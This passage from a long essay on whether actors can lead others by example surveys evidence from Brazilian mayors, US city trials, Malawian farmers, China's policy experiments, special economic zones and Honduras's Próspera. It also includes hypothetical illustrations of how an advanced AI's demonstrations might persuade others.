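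Hjort and colleagues admit that the session may have worked by reminding mayors that such letters exist, and that a recommendation alone might have worked as well. They also chose a policy that is easy to adopt, since the letters are cheap and politically harmless.

American cities made less use of evidence from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) traces what happened after 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. In a typical trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the usual letter and others got a simpler one. City staff helped design the new versions, and lawyers and politicians had usually approved them in advance. The new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an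 average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

The cities adopted a tested version after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. They adopted one after 25% of the trials where it had done no better than the old approach, and after 30% of the trials where it had done better by a statistically significant margin. Adoption was somewhat more common after larger improvements, but with so few trials that difference could be due to chance.

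Whether the city already sent that kind of letter mattered far more. Cities kept a new version in 14 of the 21 trials that changed an existing letter or email, but continued the message in only 6 of the 52 trials that introduced one they had never sent before. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and between trials within the same city, so neither postage nor poor city management can explain it. They attribute it to inertia. An existing letter goes out every year anyway, so someone only has to change the wording, whereas a new one needs a person whose job is to send it.

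Evidence seemed to matter when cities were testing changes to messages they already sent. In the 21 trials of this kind, cities adopted 90% of the versions with statistically significant benefits and 45% of the others, though these groups are very small. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city staff what would help them adopt more of what works, the staff ranked support from their leaders highest and stronger evidence and reminders lowest.

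Each trial had taken place in the officials' own city, so they did not have to wonder whether a result from elsewhere would apply. Of the 15 who mentioned the results years later, 14 remembered them correctly. Even so, the cities gained only about a third of the benefit they would have had from adopting every version that worked. Researchers and practitioners who predicted the results came close on the overall adoption rate, at 32%, but they expected existing letters to raise adoption by only 11 percentage points, when the actual difference was 55. Anyone who hopes to lead by example could easily make the same mistake and work on better evidence when a city has no staff free to act on it.

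### Votes, party and shortcuts

A policy can also succeed in ways that have little to do with its official purpose. Politicians can learn from their neighbours whether a reform is easy to carry out and whether voters will forgive it. Gilardi found that, in some circumstances, they are more likely to copy a policy if those who enacted it elsewhere won re-election. They can also cite a neighbour's example to their own voters, since a new tax seems less unfair when nearby states already have one.

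Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2019), in *The politics of policy diffusion*, argue that the field's dominant model leaves all this in the background because it describes decision makers who judge what others have done by its policy consequences. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2022), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, add that most studies treat parties merely as filters that let some policies through, although parties also spread policies because of their values. If these critics are right, mayors may not copy a reform that halves road deaths but loses another mayor an election, and they may copy a popular one that fails. The Brazilian results suggest, however, that mayors are not motivated only by votes. Those who could not stand again were about as likely as the others to attend the session and to adopt the letters, though there were too few of them to be sure.

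Ideology affects whether officials look at the evidence. Daniel Butler, Craig Volden, Adam Dynes and Boris Shor ran experiments within national surveys of American municipal officials. The surveys described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and offered officials the chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less interested, but their reluctance shrank when the description stressed that the policy had worked or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. This is encouraging for the idea of leading by example, but the experiments measured only interest in learning more, and the American trials show that a city can fail to act on what it knows.

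Even officials who want to learn seldom do it systematically. Kurt Weyland studied how Chile's private pensions spread through Latin America and found that governments relied on three mental shortcuts. They focused on Chile because it was close and striking, without surveying what other countries had tried (psychologists call this availability). They took a few good early years as proof that the system worked (representativeness). They also stayed close to the Chilean design when their own conditions called for larger changes (anchoring). The Brazilian officials who gave too little weight to a study's size made a similar mistake. Governments may therefore copy a vivid success nearby more than it deserves and overlook a better-tested policy far away.

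### How many follow when nobody forces them

The experiment with the mayors gives the cleanest estimate because it shows what would have happened without the evidence. Of every 100 municipalities whose mayors attended, about 42 used the reminder letters, but about 32 would have done so anyway, so attending led about 10 more to use them. Most of the invited mayors stayed away, so the gain was only about four municipalities for every 100 invitations.

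Fewer governments would probably adopt a costly or divisive policy in the same time. But two years is short, and each new adopter can become an example to others, an effect Gilardi calls a "diffusion multiplier". Shipan and Volden note that the smoking laws spread in this way, with a few governments adopting them early, then many, then the last few. Neither experiment lasted long enough or covered enough policies to capture such a build-up. The smoking study did, but it cannot fully separate copying from a shared change of mind about tobacco.

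An advanced AI could produce much better evidence than any city department, but that would not help much where something other than a lack of evidence holds officials back. It might achieve more by offering to write and send the new letters for any city that asked, which would spare officials the work of starting without taking away any of their options. Officials would also have to believe the AI. Hjort and colleagues worked through an association that the mayors already trusted, and they warn that mayors might have responded differently to the same findings from another source. If the mayors' response is any guide, an AI that relied on demonstration alone would probably find that most governments had not adopted the policy after two years, even if it was cheap and the evidence was good.

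## How much can one learn from an actor far more capable than oneself?

Some successes depend much more than others on the ability of whoever achieved them. The Brazilian mayors who learned about reminder letters had no reason to think the letters worked only because of the sender's ability, since any tax office can print and post a letter. But when a grandmaster beats a club player with a strange opening, the win is almost no evidence that the opening is good. People who study the games of chess programs have the same problem on a larger scale. They can see that a more capable actor succeeded, but not how much of the success came from the method and how much from the actor's ability.

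### An illustration: maize on an AI's farm

Suppose a farmer who plants maize on ridges hears of someone who planted it in shallow pits and harvested six bags more than the farmer usually does. The difference has three parts:

*y* = *p* + *c* + *e*

Here *y* is the observed gain of six bags, and *p* is what pits would add on the farmer's own land. The term *c* is the demonstrator's advantage, including better soil, greater skill and any extra benefit that pits bring only when a skilled farmer uses them. The term *e* is luck, such as a well-timed shower.

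The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Before hearing the news, the farmer thinks pits are as likely to reduce the harvest as to increase it, so *p* has a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 2 bags. Luck has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *p*, *c* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, the farmer's best estimate of *p* is:

(*y* − mean of *c*) × 4 / (4 + var(*c*) + 1)

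The farmer subtracts the demonstrator's probable advantage, then shrinks the remainder. The fraction is the share of the variation in observed gains that comes from the method, since 4 is the variance of *p* and 1 is the variance of luck.

If the demonstrator is a neighbour much like the farmer, *c* might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A gain of six bags then implies that pits would add about four. Now suppose that an advanced AI ran the other farm and inspected every plant each morning. The farmer guesses that this added about four bags but is very unsure, so *c* has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6. The same six-bag gain now implies that pits would add only 0.2 bags.

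| Who grew the maize in pits | Harvest above the farmer's usual one | Best estimate of what pits would add | Chance that pits would help at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar neighbour | 6 bags | 4.0 bags | over 99% |
| An advanced AI | 6 bags | 0.2 bags | 54% |
| An advanced AI | 20 bags | 1.6 bags | 79% |
| The farmer's own family, with their usual tools | 2 bags | 1.6 bags | 96% |

A large advantage does not hinder learning if the observer knows its size. If the farmer knew that the AI's skill added exactly four bags, a gain of six would lead to an estimate that pits add 1.6. Without that knowledge, watching for more years hardly helps, because the AI is just as skilled every year. Even after a hundred seasons with an average gain of six bags, the farmer would still estimate that pits add about 0.2.

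A farmer who didn't account for the AI's skill would conclude that pits add 4.8 bags. If the extra weedkiller costs as much as one bag of maize, this farmer would switch to pits and, on average, end up worse off. A farmer who reasoned correctly would ignore the AI's six extra bags, though people impressed by those bags might think the farmer stubborn.

The AI could help by planting some of its own land on ridges and comparing that harvest with the one from its pits. This would remove whatever its skill adds to both harvests, but not a benefit that depends on skill, as when pits do well only if someone weeds them on exactly the right day. A better approach is to explain the method and let the farmer's family try it on a corner of their own land. If pits really add two bags, the family will harvest about two more bags. That is less impressive than the AI's result, but as the table shows, it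 raises the farmer's estimate as much as 20 extra bags on the AI's farm and leaves much less doubt.

All this depends on people being less sure of a superior actor's advantage than of a neighbour's. That seems true of an AI whose work they cannot follow, but less obviously true of a rich farmer, whose land and fertiliser anyone in the village can see.

### Whom farmers copy

*Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014) describes an experiment in Malawi that tested whether ordinary farmers make better teachers than successful ones. The experiment promoted pit planting in drier districts and a new kind of composting in wetter ones. Only about 1% of farmers planted in pits, and almost none made this kind of compost.

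J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi* reports how a lottery divided 168 villages into four groups. In 25 villages, a government adviser taught the method. In 50, the adviser trained one "lead farmer", a literate early adopter whom the village saw as a leader, and that farmer taught the others. In 45, the adviser trained five "peer farmers" whom the village considered average. The remaining 48 villages got no teaching.

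Lead farmers had more land and schooling than peer farmers, and villagers rated them as more trustworthy and better at farming. But the researchers suspected that villagers might see lead farmers as less comparable to themselves, according to Devpolicy's *Can social networks lead to more cost effective aid* (2013). Before the trial, 43% of villagers thought the average peer farmer had about as much land as they did, while 34% thought so of the lead farmer. The gap between lead farmers and other villagers is small compared with the gap between an advanced AI and a person, so this is only a mild test of how much people can learn from a far more capable actor.

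Half of the teachers could also earn a reward, worth about $80 in total for each village, if the other farmers' knowledge of the method rose by 20 percentage points in the first year or their use of it rose by 20 points in the second. A lead farmer could earn a large bag of fertiliser, and each peer farmer a package of seeds.

After two years, in villages where teachers could earn the reward, peer farmers had raised the use of pits by 10 percentage points compared with villages that had no teaching. Lead farmers had raised it by 6 points and government advisers by 5.5. For composting, the increases were 26 points with peer farmers, 14 with lead farmers and 19 with advisers. J-PAL reports larger effects for both peer and lead farmers, but also puts peer farmers well ahead.

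Without the reward, peer farmers achieved almost nothing. They barely learned the method themselves, so they had little to pass on. Ordinary people may therefore not bother to set an example unless they are rewarded for it. However, only the farmers who taught were paid, not those who copied them. Villagers also rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and knowledgeable than unrewarded ones.

Peer farmers may have done better for reasons other than being ordinary. There were five of them for every lead farmer, although they stayed 18 points ahead after BenYishay and Mobarak adjusted for the number of teachers per household. They also worked harder for the reward, so some of their success must have come from effort. According to J-PAL, 81% of rewarded peer farmers held a training or demonstration, compared with 39% of unrewarded ones.

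The more direct evidence that comparability matters comes from differences among the rewarded peer farmers. Those whose farms were no larger than their neighbours' were more persuasive, by 36 percentage points. Having many relatives in the village made no clear difference, and those who had talked to their neighbours most often before the trial were less persuasive. But farm size was not randomly assigned, so farmers with smaller farms may have been more persuasive for some other reason.

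Other farmers were also more likely to take up the new method when peer farmers used it on their own land, even after allowing for how much the peer farmers taught. A lead farmer's own use of the method made no reliable difference. One would expect this if villagers reasoned like the careful farmer in the illustration, since a good harvest on a lead farmer's land might be due to the lead farmer rather than the method.

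BenYishay and Mobarak model the same problem slightly differently. In their model, the noise in a teacher's message is the distance between teacher and learner (how much their farming conditions differ) divided by the teacher's effort. A teacher who is twice as distant must therefore try twice as hard to be equally informative. A superior actor could overcome a moderate distance with more effort, but a very large distance may require an absurd amount.

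The example that persuades the most people is not always the most useful one. Composting spread further than pit planting, but BenYishay and Mobarak found no clear evidence that it increased harvests. Rewarding peer farmers to teach pit planting raised the average maize yield by 11% to 18%, depending on the calculation. So few farmers adopted pits that an average gain this large would mean the adopters' harvests roughly doubled. That seems high, so the exact figure is doubtful. Even so, the villages seem to have copied the less useful method more. One likely reason is that many farmers had already heard of composting, whereas pits were new to most.

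Farmers of similar ability can also fail to learn from each other. Munshi (2004), in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population*, studied the new wheat and rice varieties of India's Green Revolution. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' results, but rice growers did not. Growing conditions varied more in the rice regions, and the new rice was more sensitive to features of a farm that others could not observe, so a neighbour's good harvest was a poor guide to one's own. Rice growers seem to have made up for this by experimenting more on their own land, as the farmer's family does in the illustration.

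People may also fail to learn from others like themselves. CDEP's *Barriers to Social Learning Among Smallholder Farms* (2022) notes that information often travels surprisingly little between farmers, and cites research in which farmers did not know how their neighbours farmed.

### China's trial policies

The farmers in India and Malawi seem to have discounted successes that might not apply to them. China's central government has done this less well, despite having far more data and staff than any farmer. Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020 (*Policy Experimentation in China*, 2025; the 2021 working paper of the same title has the detailed figures).

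A ministry usually starts by publishing guidelines and choosing a few provinces, cities or counties as "experimentation points". These places write their own plans and try the policy, often in several rounds. If the ministry likes the results, it presents some of the sites as models and extends the policy to the whole country, a process called "from point to surface". Some trials take place in special zones such as Shenzhen, which test whole bundles of policies. About 54% of the experiments became national policies, and most of the others stopped spreading.

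This is only partly leading by example, because local governments must follow a national policy whether or not the trials impressed them. But the central government is free to decide whether a trial is convincing, so its decisions show how well an observer with great resources learns from demonstrations.

In 81% of the experiments, the trial sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part. The difference was statistically significant in about half of the experiments, even though many had few sites. This went against official policy, since the commission that guides national reforms wants trial sites to be "fairly representative".

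Wang and Yang found that simple policies had slightly less typical sites than complicated ones, which suggests that richer places weren't chosen mainly because they might be better at running complicated trials. They attribute nearly half of the bias in site selection to politics. Local leaders who took part in successful experiments were more likely to win promotion, and leaders with the most to gain joined more experiments. When a new minister took office, provinces where the minister had once worked received about 29% more of that ministry's experiments. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest.

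Local leaders worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. Each new experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant area, such as agriculture, by about 5%. Leaders with good promotion prospects increased spending the most. When the policies went national, Wang and Yang found no such increase in counties that had not taken part in the trials. The trials therefore tested the policies together with extra money and attention that the rest of the country would not get.

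These local advantages would not have misled the central government if it had corrected for them. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at sources of luck unrelated to the policy on trial. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on how flat the county is and on national interest rates. If such luck doubled a trial county's land revenue in one year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The chance rose by 7.1 points when a trial city got a new leader whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger. These effects are small compared with the 54% of trials that went national, but they would not have appeared if the government had fully corrected for local advantages.

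The policies' average effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller after they went national than in the trials. Some of this drop would have happened even if the trial sites had been typical, because the government extends the policies whose trials looked best, and some of those results were due to luck. The gains also went disproportionately to places that resembled the trial sites, which were mostly richer.

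Testing a reform at typical sites can correct a false impression left by early successes. One reform let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the prefectures between them, to give counties more control over money. More than 1,100 counties took part between 2003 and 2013. The early sites were mostly rich, and the reform seemed to help them, so a government that looked only at those sites would have seen mostly gains. Later rounds included many poorer counties, where growth suffered. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the whole country. The trial ended in 2015, and the reform never became national policy.

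Such bias is not inevitable. Wang and Yang cite an American energy-saving programme that also started in unusually favourable places, but also research that found little of this bias among the American states that pioneer new policies, or in trials of microcredit and cash payments to poor families. Wang and Yang do not estimate whether China would have done better without its trials. It may well have done worse, since the trials gave it a chance to drop nearly half of the policies before imposing them on everyone.

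*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) suggests that the places receiving a policy can correct some of these errors if they are free to do so. The study traced policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new ideas came from local governments, and roughly two-thirds of those spread to several other prefectures within three years. After 2013 the central government tightened its control, and local governments became twice as likely to copy its directives word for word. Industrial policies from the central government fitted local industries and investment 18% to 22% less well. For instance, provinces with little wind built unprofitable wind farms. Luo and colleagues estimate that such mismatches cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output.

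When Chinese officials were left to themselves, however, their choices depended on more than what worked. Adoption of a policy fell by about 40% after the official who devised it left, so much of its spread had apparently depended on that person's salesmanship. Cities whose leaders were rivals for promotion were also less likely to learn from each other.

### Results that ordinary people can repeat

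An advanced AI could avoid these mistakes if it wanted others to learn from its results. For example, it could test its safer junctions in towns chosen by lottery, so that poor towns had the same chance as rich ones. It could have each town's engineers do the work within the town's budget, and publish how many hours it had spent advising them. It could then withdraw for two years to show whether the gains lasted. The results would probably look worse than if the AI had done everything itself, so the company selling it might prefer the more impressive version, much as ambitious Chinese officials did.

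The AI could also publish a forecast for every town before the trial began. If its forecasts proved accurate, other towns would have some reason to believe what it predicted for them, even if they didn't know how capable it was. Each forecast would be of the town's own gain, which is hard to infer from the AI's own success. Ordinary towns would still have to try the junctions first so that the forecasts could be checked.

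The comparison with farmers fails in one important respect, because a poor farmer cannot borrow a rich neighbour's soil but may be able to hire the AI that ran the demonstration. The AI would then supply the skill that the method needs, and the farmer might get most of the 20 extra bags. But the farmer would be buying a service rather than learning a better way to farm, and would lose most of the gain if the AI became too expensive or its owner withdrew it. The 20-bag figure is therefore relevant to someone deciding whether to hire the AI, but a farmer who wants to work without it can expect about 1.6 extra bags.

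## Have special economic zones and charter cities changed the countries around them?

A country can't easily test a new court system or property law on a small scale, because such rules usually apply to everyone at once. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed that a government could get around this by setting aside empty land for a charter city, a new city with its own founding rules. People who liked the rules could move in, and everyone else could watch how it went.

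Nobody has yet built a charter city on the scale Romer had in mind, so most of the evidence comes from special economic zones. More than a hundred countries have these zones, where tax, trade or business rules differ from those in the rest of the country.

### Why Romer wanted new cities

In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, Romer (2010) asks why poor countries readily copy technologies from rich ones but are much slower to copy rules, even rules that have clearly worked. For example, some governments prevent overfishing by giving each fisherman a tradable share of the total catch. The shares become worthless if the fish disappear, so their owners have a reason to protect the stock. Political opposition still keeps many governments from doing the same.

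Romer argues that nations struggle to reform because of their rules for changing rules. To reform a whole nation, leaders have to persuade everyone, and sometimes coerce those who remain unconvinced. In his view, a new city needs neither consensus nor coercion, because everyone who lives under its rules has chosen to move there.

Romer's example of a successful reform in an existing city shows how difficult such reforms are. Most people in Stockholm opposed a charge for driving into the centre at busy times. The city introduced it anyway for a seven-month trial and added buses, and afterwards 52% of residents voted to keep it. The trial seems to have changed people's minds, but drivers could not opt out, and the vote was close. Romer thinks many people would happily move to a new city with a congestion charge and clear roads, even if they would vote against the charge at home.

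He expected older places to respond to new ones much as established companies respond to new competitors. When discount shops changed American retailing in the 1960s, the department store company Dayton-Hudson set up a separate division called Target and let it hire its own people and make its own rules. Target did so well that it eventually took over the whole company.

Fuller's *Charter Cities Basics* lists what a charter city needs: uninhabited land that a host government offers voluntarily, a charter setting out the rules, and freedom for residents to come and go. Somebody must also guarantee that the charter will last. This could be the host government or, if investors don't trust it to keep its word, one or more foreign governments.

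Romer's plan for charter cities respects the choices of people who move in. It offers less to those who already live next door, or to citizens who never wanted their government to give up the land. New residents may not have much say either. In one version, a city manager with wide powers would run the city and answer to the host country's elected leaders, as a central banker does.

### What China copied from Hong Kong

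Romer's main evidence is Hong Kong. Britain took Hong Kong Island from China in 1842, at the end of a war, so the standard case of leading by example began with force. Romer attributes this to "accidents of history", which understates the fact that it was a conquest. But Britain did not make China copy Hong Kong, and large numbers of Chinese people chose to move there. By the late 1970s, when average income in China was about 3% of the American level, people in the neighbouring province of Guangdong could see how much better off they might be.

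In the late 1970s, tens of thousands of people from mainland China were slipping across the border into Hong Kong each year. In 1979 Guangdong's Communist Party leaders asked the central government for permission to run the province's economy more freely. In 1980 the central government made Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong, one of four special economic zones. Foreign firms could set up factories there and employ local workers under market rules much like Hong Kong's. Shenzhen's administrators still answered to Beijing, which is why the economist Paul Romer compares the city to Target, a discount chain started by a department store company. In 1984 the government extended many of the zones' privileges to fourteen more coastal cities.

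Land leasing is the clearest example of a practice spreading from Hong Kong, then a British colony, to a Chinese zone and then to the whole of China. Hong Kong's government kept ownership of nearly all land and leased it to developers. In December 1987 Shenzhen copied this by auctioning the right to use a plot for 50 years, although China's constitution banned such transfers. Four months later the national legislature amended the constitution to allow them. No foreigner had required any of this, but the speed of the amendment suggests that Beijing was already inclined to agree.

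Shenzhen had other advantages that were hard to copy. Manufacturers in Hong Kong faced rising wages and could move their factories a few miles to Shenzhen while still using Hong Kong's port, banks and managers. They supplied most of the early foreign investment. Shantou, further up the coast, became a special zone at the same time under similar rules, and many overseas Chinese families had roots there, but it grew far less than Shenzhen.

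The central government had also begun to reform before the zones produced any results. In the late 1970s some villages started dividing collective fields among households and letting each family sell its surplus. By 1984 nearly all of rural China farmed this way. Much of the early fall in Chinese poverty took place in these villages and can't be credited to Shenzhen. Deng Xiaoping, who led the reforms, had visited Japan and Singapore in 1978 and had more than one foreign success to learn from.

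Schukraft and Bernard, of the research group Rethink Priorities, are therefore very unsure how much Shenzhen contributed to China's liberalisation. They mention pressure from countries that wanted to trade with China as another possible cause. They also question whose mind a free-market city would change, since a leader who agrees to host one usually believes in markets already. A leader who doesn't believe in them can ignore even a spectacular success next door, as North Korea has ignored South Korea's.

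One answer is that the city may persuade the leader's colleagues. After the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in 1989, conservatives in the Chinese government tried to slow the market reforms. Deng, by then in his late eighties and formally retired, travelled to Shenzhen in 1992 and held up its success as proof that the reforms should continue, and they soon sped up again. Deng needed no convincing, but Shenzhen was a Chinese city that had grown rich under the party's control, so it was probably more persuasive to his opponents than anything in Hong Kong. The zones therefore seem to have made reform faster and harder to reverse, though China would very likely have opened its economy to some extent without them.

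### Growth, neighbours and national reform

A successful zone might grow quickly, enrich the areas around it, and lead the rest of the country to adopt its rules. Only the third effect would count as leading by example, but researchers have measured it far less often than growth.

The strongest evidence that zones raise growth comes from China. *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2016) uses data from 1988 to 2010 to compare how output changed in cities that received a national-level zone with how it changed in cities without one. It finds that a zone left a city's output about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, mostly because zones attracted more investment in buildings and machinery. The result also held in inland provinces, where the government chose the cities by administrative criteria, so the effect probably wasn't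 just due to giving zones to cities that were already about to grow quickly.

*The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) compares Chinese municipalities that got zones early with those that got them later. The zones brought in new foreign investment, and wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Later zones had smaller benefits and drew more firms from other places. By then much of China had adopted similar rules, so smaller benefits are what one would expect if a zone's advantage comes from being different from its surroundings.

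Zones in other countries have done worse. In *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries*, Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019) used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries. They found that zones struggle to keep growing after their early years. Lights are a rough measure, since a factory can start making more valuable goods without getting brighter. Schukraft and Bernard reviewed the research and concluded that most zones grow about as fast as their country, and many grow more slowly. They found no policy that the fast-growing zones had in common, so a government planning a zone would not know which rules to choose.

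A zone that only keeps pace with its country may still have done some good. Matching the national average could be an achievement for a zone in a declining region, but would be disappointing for one next to a busy port. The Chinese studies deal with this better because they estimate what would have happened without the zone. Even so, the average zone outside China has clearly not matched Shenzhen's success.

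Gains to neighbouring areas also seem modest. Alder and colleagues found that Chinese zones tended to help nearby cities rather than draw resources away from them. According to Schukraft and Bernard, any such benefits in other countries reach only areas right next to the zone. A zone might bring jobs and customers to the next town, but that does not mean anyone there has learned from the zone's rules.

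Most of the evidence on whether countries adopt their zones' policies nationally comes from China, where the central government could easily copy its own zones. Schukraft and Bernard doubt that another country could gain as much, because China had an enormous population and started unusually far from a market economy. A zone could even delay national reform. The exporters who suffer most from slow customs offices have the strongest reason to campaign for better ones, but they may stop once they can move into a zone with a faster one.

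Advocates of charter cities can fairly reply that ordinary zones test a weaker idea than theirs. A typical zone offers tax breaks and quicker customs but keeps the national courts and police, while a charter city would replace most local institutions. Advocates think institutions explain most of the difference between rich and poor regions, so they wouldn't expect changing only the taxes to achieve much. Schukraft and Bernard answer that if governments can't reliably design a simple zone, they will probably find it harder to design a whole legal system.

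The two sides disagree more about how often the best case will happen than about how good it would be. Schukraft and Bernard's own model gives charter cities an average return of 127 times the investment over 50 years, but also a 40% to 50% chance of a negative return. A few huge successes account for most of that average. They estimate that a city would cost between $500 million and $10 billion, take a decade or more to build after years of planning, and need another ten years before anyone could judge it fairly. A government would therefore have to wait more than twenty years for the results. Schukraft and Bernard suggest that smaller reform zones in populated areas could provide much of the same information sooner and more cheaply.

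### Honduras and Próspera

Romer first tried to persuade Madagascar to host a charter city. Its president, Marc Ravalomanana, was reportedly interested, but he lost power in March 2009 after protests fuelled partly by reports that a South Korean company would lease a vast area of farmland. It is uncertain how firmly he had agreed to the charter city, or whether the idea added to the protesters' anger.

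Honduras, which was in a deep crisis after a coup in 2009, went further. In 2011 its Congress amended the constitution to allow "special development regions" based on Romer's idea. Romer expected to lead a commission that would keep the project transparent. He left in September 2012, after learning that the government had made an agreement with a developer without telling the commission.

By then opponents had collected signatures across the country and filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history of the zones that firmly sides with the opponents. In October 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the regions violated national sovereignty and the constitutional form of government. Two months later Congress dismissed four judges who had opposed the regions. In January 2013 it passed a new constitutional amendment, and later that year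 a law, creating Employment and Economic Development Zones (ZEDEs, from their Spanish initials). These had much the same powers as the regions the court had rejected. The Supreme Court, whose membership had changed, upheld them in 2014.

Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, was the first to open. The American company Honduras Próspera, backed by Silicon Valley investors, applied to create it in 2017, and the government approved it that December. The zone has its own commercial law, registries and arbitration centre. By its own account, it has attracted more than $120 million of private investment from the United States. In 2021 the government signed an agreement with the company promising legal stability, and amended it that November, ten days before a presidential election.

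Xiomara Castro won that election after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 the government published one decree repealing the ZEDE law and another meant to remove the zones from the constitution, as ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) records. Congress never completed the constitutional change. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by majority vote that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. According to Sarmiento's *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (2026), the court held that they violated unamendable articles of the constitution on territory, justice and economic planning.

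In its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the investor Honduras Próspera argues that Honduras invited it in, promised it 50 years of legal stability, and then broke the promise. It accuses Castro's government of packing the court that made the 2024 ruling. The zones' opponents think the court of 2014 was just as compromised, because Congress had removed the judges who stood in its way. So neither ruling persuaded the losing side that Honduras had decided fairly.

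In December 2022 the company had taken Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. Reports put the claim at $10.7 billion or $10.8 billion. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Honduras* equates that to roughly 60% of the country's 2026 budget. The claim is also about 90 times the American investment that Próspera says it has attracted. The claim is so large because the company bases it on the income it says the project would have earned, rather than on what it spent.

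Honduras gave notice in February 2024 that it was leaving ICSID, and its membership ended on 25 August, as ICSID (2024) had announced. Próspera's case went ahead because it had started earlier. A conservative government under Nasry Asfura took office in January 2026 and reversed the decision. Honduras ratified the ICSID convention on 17 July, and membership took effect on 16 August, according to ICSID (2026). IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that the government wanted to restore "legal security" and attract investment in infrastructure and energy. In *Honduran and International Allies Issue Statement Denouncing Honduras Return to ICSID*, published by the Institute for Policy Studies, 55 civil society organisations opposed the return because they fear that more claims like Próspera's will stop the state from acting in the public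 interest.

Rejoining ICSID did not make the zones legal again. They were still "legally void" in September 2026 (Cruz, 2026, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*). Próspera was operating anyway, and that month it swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, responded with a criminal complaint accusing two people connected with the zone of treason and usurping public office (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). The next day Próspera proposed talks, which the country's National Anticorruption Council had already called for. The arbitrators had not yet decided the case and planned to inspect the investments in October.

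Some of Próspera's neighbours had complaints about outside investors before the zone existed. Criterio.hn's *ZEDE Próspera* describes a man from the nearby village of Crawfish Rock, where his family has lived for 35 years. Over the decades he has watched the dollar become the local currency and land pass from islanders to foreigners, some of whom control access to public beaches. By Criterio.hn's count, Próspera now includes about 3% of the island. The company says it had support from neighbouring communities and invested in them. Both accounts may be true of different people, and nobody seems to have held a vote to measure support among the villagers.

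### Why China copied Shenzhen and Honduras resisted Próspera

Hong Kong must have been at least as offensive to Chinese leaders as Próspera is to its Honduran critics, because a foreign power had taken it by force and China could not change its rules. But China copied Hong Kong in a separate city that Chinese officials ran and Beijing could close at any time, so leaders who wanted Hong Kong's prosperity did not have to accept British rule to get it. Hondurans who liked some of Próspera's rules had no version of their own to support. They could only accept or reject a zone that foreigners had designed and largely ran.

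It also mattered who would bear the losses if the experiment ended. If the Chinese government had given up on Shenzhen, it would have lost some investment and pride. Honduras faces a claim worth more than half of its annual public spending for ending an arrangement that its voters had turned against. Romer wanted people to be free to leave a charter city, but his scheme does not make it as easy for a country to stop hosting one.

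Investors have good reason to want protection from later governments, since few people would put their savings into a city that the next president could abolish. Romer suggested foreign guarantors because some governments can't make believable promises. Honduras did promise this protection, and its courts had upheld the law behind it. Holding a government to its word is different from making an unprovoked threat. But the more firmly one government binds its successors, the less the zone is an example that the country is free to reject.

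The comparison has a serious weakness because China's government did not allow the kind of opposition that stopped the Honduran zones. Farmers around Shenzhen lost their fields to the new city and could not vote against it or bring 50 lawsuits. Some of the apparent willingness to copy may only reflect the silence of people who objected. Honduras shows what can happen when objectors are able to speak, although a zone that started with a fair vote and intact courts might have met much less resistance. More than one Honduran party was hostile to the zones, since the state brought its treason complaint under the conservative government that had just returned to ICSID.

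An advanced AI that offered to run a model town would face the same choice between security for those who join and freedom for the host country. It might do better than Próspera because it might not need to earn a profit. It could agree to leave whenever the host asked, with compensation limited to what residents and businesses had spent. It could also help the host's own officials run a second town under rules they chose, as Beijing did in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. A government might copy the second town even if it would never let the AI run another one.

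## Does admiration move other states as much as payments and force do?

Chinese leaders copied Hong Kong partly because they wanted to be as rich as it was. In 1990, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye began writing about this kind of attraction as "soft power", the ability to get what one wants by attracting others rather than coercing or paying them. Nye's *Soft Power and Higher Education* traces it to three sources: a country's culture, where others find it attractive; its political values, if it lives up to them; and its foreign policy, when others think it legitimate.

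Nye writes that governments can "attract or repel others by the influence of their example", so soft power overlaps with leading by example. But he also counts some less open methods, such as manipulating the political agenda until others stop asking for things that seem unrealistic. Soft power also has a different aim, which is to get others to do what suits the attractive country. Suppose a town copies the junctions of the city with the safe streets but votes against the city's plan for a regional airport. The city has set a good example but gained no soft power over the airport. Another town might back the airport because it admires the city, yet never rebuild a junction. Most research on soft power has looked for this kind of political support rather than imitation.

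### Why liking a country may change nothing

Attraction gives a country power only if people abroad notice something they like, think better of the country because of it, and then affect what their own government does, and any of these steps can fail.

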